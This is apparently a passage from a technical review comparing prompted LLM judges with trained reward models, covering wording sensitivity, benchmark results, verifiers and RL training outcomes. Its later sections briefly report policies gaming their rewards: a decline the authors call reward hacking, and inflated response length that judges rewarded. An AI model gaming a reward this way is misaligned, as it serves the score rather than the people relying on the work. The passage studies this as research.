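None of these studies compares the readouts under the same rewordings. The four that measure the size of the wording effect use written ratings or verdicts, so we have to infer the likely differences between readouts partly from how each one works.

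An expected rating should change less than a written one. In the earlier example, the judge gave R1 a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. If a new wording changes them to 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, the most probable rating changes from 8 to 9, while the mean rises only from 8.25 to 8.36.

The closest experimental evidence is the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that the mean was steadier than the mode when they gave Llama a longer scale. They changed the scale rather than the wording, so their result supports the expected rating only indirectly.

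How rewording affects the yes-probability depends on whether it shifts the log-odds of all responses equally. R1 and R2 had illustrative yes-probabilities of 0.88 and 0.31, or log-odds of 2.0 and −0.8. If a more lenient question adds 1.0 to both log-odds, the probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.55. The judge now approves R2, the ocean explanation, but R1 still ranks first. A shared shift can therefore change verdicts and make any fixed cutoff unreliable, but it doesn't affect best-of-n, because the order can change only if the shift differs between responses.

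When a judge compares two responses directly, a change in leniency that applies equally to both doesn't affect the result, because the judge only picks the better one. Rewording the prompt can still change which qualities the judge favors. If one version stresses clarity and another stresses accuracy, R2 could do better under the first.

Some probability-based scores may be more sensitive to rewording. Hua and colleagues (2025), as described by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring answers by their likelihood or by strict matching, and that scores from a judge vary less. Their argument concerns models answering test questions, so it may not apply to a judge's own token probabilities.

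Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, did read token probabilities under different prompts. Five open models chose between "A" and "B" for 619 pairs, under both orders and three sets of instructions. The standard version asked for the better response, the "strict" version said that any material error should lose, and the third told the judge to check the facts first. The researchers model each result as

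log-odds for the first response = a × q + b + δ + κ + noise

Here q is the preference shared by the judges, a is how strongly one judge follows it, and b is that judge's general lean. For each prompt condition, δ is the shift common to all judges, and κ is one judge's departure from that shift.

This study doesn't show how much the instructions alone changed the probabilities. The strict version also changes the standard, so a different answer may be correct. Stricter instructions should help the first response in some pairs and the second in others, but the model can't represent this because it uses the same δ and κ for every pair. The estimated shifts therefore probably reflect position bias more than sensitivity to instructions.

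To be fair to all the readouts, a future comparison could measure the share of pairs whose winner changes when the prompt is reworded, and subtract the share whose winner changes when the same prompt is run again. Measuring how often scores match exactly would make the expected rating look worst, since almost any rewording changes its decimals.

### Is it worth averaging over several wordings?

If a developer can make several calls, varying the wording should be better than repeating one prompt. For example, if ratings vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise between calls has a standard deviation of 0.3, one call has a typical error of 0.58. Averaging five calls with the same wording reduces this only to 0.52, because the error from that wording remains. Averaging five calls with different wordings reduces it to 0.26.

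Subasic and colleagues' results are consistent with a benefit. The table shows the correlation with human scores on their three datasets.

| Method | Calls | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default wording | 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five wordings | 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Majority of five, where one exists | 5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The last row has the highest correlations, but it leaves out cases with no majority, which made up more than 40% of the non-binary ratings and probably include many of the hardest ones. When the researchers used the average for those cases instead, the correlations fell to 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, lower than with the plain average on two of the three datasets.

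Subasic and colleagues did not compare five wordings with five repeats of one wording, so some of the gain may come from averaging alone. Some may also come from breaking ties, which an expected rating does with one call. They also did not test whether extra wordings improve an expected rating.

To reduce the number of model calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first rating will match the majority. If it predicts a match, the system skips the other wordings. They estimate that this takes about two calls per rating instead of five.

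That estimate is probably too low for ratings with more than two levels. It assumes that 69% of all ratings can skip the extra calls, but 69% is the share the classifier recognises among ratings that match the majority, and only 44% of these ratings do. The classifier also wrongly lets through 15% of the others, so about 39% would skip the extra calls (0.44 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 0.15), and the average would be about three calls. For yes/no questions, the default wording matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so extra wordings add little.

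Ba and colleagues use varied prompts to find verdicts that need human review. Their risk score combines the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement and the estimated shifts between prompt conditions. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the majority verdict of the five judges was wrong for 37.1% of all pairs and for 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

The best alternative reached 26.5% using only the original prompt. The accepted half has about 42 pairs, so the difference is roughly one error, while the number of calls per pair rises from 5 to 30. The risk score also did better than the alternatives on two datasets that had no prompt variations, so its advantage may not come mainly from the extra prompts.

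A simpler precaution is to use the same wording for all scores that will be compared. Any leniency the wording introduces then shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Fixing the wording doesn't remove effects that differ between responses, or make the scores comparable with those from another team's prompt.

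## Do prompted scores agree with trained reward models?

Prompted judges and trained reward models can be equally accurate and still choose different responses. Reward models tend to match human choices better when their training data resemble the test data, while the strongest judges have done better on mathematics. Both share several weaknesses when used as training rewards, and benchmark accuracy poorly predicts which will train the better model.

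"Agreement" can mean that two scorers choose the same responses, match human choices equally well, or produce equally good models when used for training. They can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the others.

### How often do they choose the same response?

Suppose a judge and a reward model each choose correctly on 80 of 100 pairs. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 pairs. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 40 pairs and agree on 60. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 68.

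Researchers rarely measure how often prompted scores and trained reward models agree. They usually compare each scorer with the preference labels, and those accuracies only set limits on the agreement. If two scorers are tested on the same pairs, they must disagree on a share of pairs at least as large as the difference between their accuracies.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote a verdict on each pair of responses. Both were tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether style distracts a scorer from content. The reward model was right on 68.0% of the pairs and the judge on 88.1%, so they disagreed on at least 20%. In mathematics, the reward model was right on 59.5% and the judge on 95.7%, so they disagreed on at least 36%. On safety questions,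 their accuracies were 91.2% and 92.0%, so they may have agreed almost completely.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares a prompted judge with a trained reward model on creative writing. The reward model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and it was right on 79% of new pairs. An untrained 4B judge that reasoned before its verdict agreed with it on only 60.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training the judge on the reward model's choices raised agreement to 83.2%. The reward model writes "A" or "B" instead of giving a scalar score, so this comparison is close to, but not the same as, one with a scalar reward model.

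A reward model's agreement with prompted scores also depends on which model is the judge, because judges disagree with each other. On LLMAdBench, the benchmark of advertisements placed in answers, Ai and colleagues found an average kappa of about 0.4 between pairs of leading models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa above 0.86 between Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o when both checked exam answers against a reference answer. Agreement with a reward model is therefore more likely to vary by judge on matters of taste than on questions with a known answer.

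Even a high correlation would not prove that prompted scores agree with trained reward models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators and found a correlation of at least 0.80 for 36 of them. Of the 36, only 27 also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

None of these studies compares different ways of reading a score from the model's output, so it is still unknown whether a yes-probability or an expected rating comes closer to a reward model's ranking than a written verdict does.

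### Which kind does better on RewardBench 2?

Each question in *RewardBench 2* has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The exception is a set of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these questions, a scorer should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

A reward model scores each of the four responses separately and earns a point if the correct one scores highest. The researchers tested each judge with two prompts, one asking it to pick the best response and one asking it to rate each response from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. A correct response that tied with one other for the top rating earned half a point. The table shows some of the leading scores from June 2025, in percent.

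| Model | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

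Skywork, an 8B reward model, beat much larger general models on average, but both Gemini models were clearly better at mathematics. Skywork's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was largest on staying on topic. Its training data probably explains part of that lead, because when the researchers trained their own reward models on Skywork's preference data, the models improved particularly on staying on topic and on safety.

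The judges could also have lost points because of how their ratings were extracted. The researchers note that the judges often gave several responses the same rating, but did not try expected ratings, which can break such ties.

The wording of the question matters too. To check the labels in the factual category, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four responses was most accurate and discarded the questions on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore chosen the labelled response on every remaining question, yet it scored only 73.3% as a judge on those same questions.

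These models are now more than a year old, and newer papers often change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the questions with several right answers, uses 500 others to develop its judging instructions, and has the judge pick from four shuffled responses. Its averages therefore can't be compared with those in the table.

Reward models have also improved on other benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists an older Skywork 8B model at 72.1% on RM-Bench and a newer one at 82.6%. Comparing DeepSeek-R1's 88.1% with the score of Xu and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on only 6,766 pairs, therefore overstates how far trained reward models fall behind.

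### What does training on human choices add?

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers are a poor measure of taste. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted judges and a trained reward model on 6,858 votes by people who had each compared two websites built by AI. The reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, was trained on 20,160 earlier votes of the same kind. The best prompted judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had no such training but was given every pair in both orders.

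Gemini, the prompted judge, matched 65.6% of the votes when it received only each site's code. Adding a recording of an AI agent trying out the site raised this to 69.1%, while the reward model matched 70–71% with the same inputs. The recording's 3.5-point gain was larger than the remaining gap of roughly 1–2 points between the judge and the reward model.

Training made a bigger difference on LLMAdBench. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on human choices between two positions for the same advertisement, then tested it on new conversations. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

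| Judge | Advertisement labelled "sponsored" | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of eight untrained leading models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The small model was worse than all eight leading models before training, but afterward it beat each of them and their majority vote.

A majority vote among models can't remove a preference that most of them share. People most often preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer, but seven of the eight leading models preferred it at the end. When the advertisement was labelled, people also preferred it at the end, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a much stronger preference for that position. In a Bradley–Terry fit with scores that add up to 1 across four positions, the end scored 0.36 for people and 0.85 for Claude.

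The trained judge still outputs words rather than a scalar, so the improvement comes from training on human choices. Some of the improvement may come from learning how often people declare a tie. The judge's accuracy is also low in absolute terms, and nothing suggests that it would judge explanations of the sky better than the larger models.

### Training the "yes" token

A developer can combine the two approaches by training a judge's yes-probability directly. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did this for mathematics and word puzzles. Their model reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The loss is the usual next-token loss on the final word:

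loss = −log P("Yes") for a correct solution

loss = −log P("No") for an incorrect solution

The score is P("Yes"), the probability the model gives to the word "Yes". Like a conventional verifier, the model learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect, but a conventional verifier puts its score on a separate output. Because this model scores with an ordinary word, it keeps its ability to write and can learn to check a solution step by step before it answers. The researchers also trained the model to write correct solutions, weighting that part of the loss by λ.

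To train the reasoning version, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a correct solution and had it write example checks, then kept only those that reached the right verdict. The trained verifier writes 32 chains of thought without seeing the correct solution. Its score is the average of P("Yes") over them, which estimates the marginal probability described earlier.

In one example problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution gives a total of $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier scored it 0.0015.

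A 9B reasoning verifier, used to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, verifiers trained only on school arithmetic raised the share from 28% to 44.6%. The reasoning verifiers did better than conventional verifiers and untrained judges, though the untrained judge in the mathematics tests was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is weak by current standards.

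Su and colleagues later used the verdict token's probability as a training reward. Their verifier is also given a reference answer, and it outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They collected 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B on responses that another model generated during reinforcement learning, then trained a 7B model to reproduce those verdicts. The responses had the changing quality and messy formatting that a verifier has to handle in real training.

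A 7B model trained with the new verifier's rewards answered exam questions better than Qwen2.5-72B itself. However, so did a model trained with a reward that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. It scored 57.2% on mathematics, against 47.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, so outperforming the larger model is weak evidence for the verifier.

Judges can also look for evidence while scoring. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a judge open rubrics, reference answers and code-checking tools as each case required, and found that it beat ordinary judge prompts in best-of-n selection and in training. A scalar reward model that scores a response in one pass cannot look for evidence this way.

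### Asking the judge only when the reward model is unsure

Xu and colleagues used the disagreement between their two scorers to save computation. Their reward model handles the pairs it is sure about and sends the others to DeepSeek-R1. It reads both responses together and estimates the gap between their scores, along with an uncertainty:

u = sqrt(1 + λ × variance)

The variance is large when a pair is unlike the training data, and λ sets how much this matters. A close call on a familiar kind of pair doesn't raise u. People may disagree about such a pair, and a stronger judge can't resolve that.

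The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, with the same number of randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Time with the most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge gave about 70% of the possible improvement in a little over half the time needed to send them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so counting calls slightly overstates the saving, but routing by uncertainty still gave more improvement than random routing in the same amount of time.

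The benefit in training was much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B won 24.5% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark before this training, 28.1% after training with the reward model alone, and 29.8% when the judge handled 18% of the pairs. Giving the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs resulted in 28.5%. Xu and colleagues did not train a model with the judge alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much using the judge for every pair would have helped.

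The training used only the direction of the judge's verdict, because the software converted any win to a probability close to 1 and a tie to 0.5.

### Do they train equally good models?

Raychev and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of trained and untrained judges as rewards. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on story choices made by their 32B model. Some judges learned to answer directly through imitation, while others learned to reason first through reinforcement learning. Each judge then compared pairs of new stories, and the researchers used its choices to train a policy model with DPO. The 32B model rated the resulting policies on an Elo scale.

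With direct 4B judges, the policy peaked at 961 points when the judge was trained and 476 when it was untrained, a gap that corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons. With a trained reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 for the policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge. This decline looks like the reward hacking described earlier.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32B model on fixed pairs of stories more often than the direct judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak. An intermediate version of a 4B reasoning judge could also train a better policy than the final version, even though the final version was more accurate.

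This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Liu, Yu and colleagues that only reasoning judges trained models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The choice of reference model may explain the difference, since in both studies the judges that did better resembled the model that graded the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues' reference model reasoned before rating, while Raychev and colleagues' answers directly and learned by imitation. A follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

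The gap between accuracy and usefulness in training is even larger for scalar reward models. *RewardBench 2* includes two that were trained on the same preference data with the same settings, but from different starting models. Each was then used to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO.

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, the same as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
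| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, so training with the more accurate reward model barely improved it, although that model was better at picking the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Accuracy is thus a useful guide to how well a reward model chooses among responses, but a reward model used for training also has to suit the policy.

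The available evidence on prompted judges doesn't show a similar problem, although one might be expected because the judge usually comes from a different model family than the policy.

### Changing only the judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five judges. Each judge received the same prompt and rubrics, and gave one rating for the whole rubric. The table shows the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, under two limits on response length. The results for the shorter limit come from a sample of 1,000 questions.

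| Judge in training | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Responses at the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | 0.266 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.310 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 0.208 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.296 | 43% |

With the longer limit, scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, so changing the judge changed the score about as much as the smallest improvement from training (0.257 to 0.296). Qwen3-235B is from the same family as the policy but produced the second-lowest score, so a shared family did not determine the result here.

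GPT-4o-mini both trained one of the models and graded the test, so its grades could have favoured that model. However, GLM-5.3-Flash, a grader from another family, produced a similar ranking. The best judge for medicine was not the best for everything. DeepSeek came a close second on HealthBench but last on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

### Longer responses

The right-hand columns show that the judges also rewarded length. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the model's responses reached the shorter limit, which probably cut off many of them before they reached the important points. The model scored worse than the untrained model with this limit, but much better than it with the longer one. The ranking of the judges also depends on the limit. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest with the longer limit, but lower than the one trained with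 Gemini when the limit was shorter.

A length penalty during training fixed most of this for GPT-4o-mini. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 43% to 0.2%, and the score with the shorter limit rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

Scalar reward models can cause the same problem. Chi and colleagues trained one website-building model with a reward model that read only the code, and another with a reward model that saw only recordings of the site in use, so it couldn't reward code length directly. The model trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other model.

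The two kinds of scorer share other faults. Xu and colleagues' reward model was right on only 44.9% of the RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response had the more appealing style, which is worse than guessing. *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models favor text from their own base model's family, a bias that researchers had already documented in judges.

### Did expected ratings make a better reward?

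Liu and colleagues also combined the expected ratings of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, using the confidence weights described earlier. The model trained with the combined ratings scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below the models trained with either judge alone (0.338 and 0.339).

The score rose to 0.364 when the researchers also ignored responses on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The software gave each of these responses the average reward of the others in its group, so that the response had no effect on training. With this filter, expected ratings did much better than whole-number ratings, which scored 0.295.

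These gains are less certain than they look. The researchers chose the cutoff by testing several values, with a different pair of judges, on the 1,000-question sample from HealthBench itself. Ignoring none of the responses gave a score of 0.314, ignoring 2% gave 0.273, and ignoring 5% gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% should do worse than ignoring none or 5%, so differences between training runs probably contributed. The difference between 0.273 and 0.330 is larger than the whole range between the five judges.

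On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs per method, the filtered combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the single judges' scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, which is better evidence than the HealthBench scores that the choice of judge matters.
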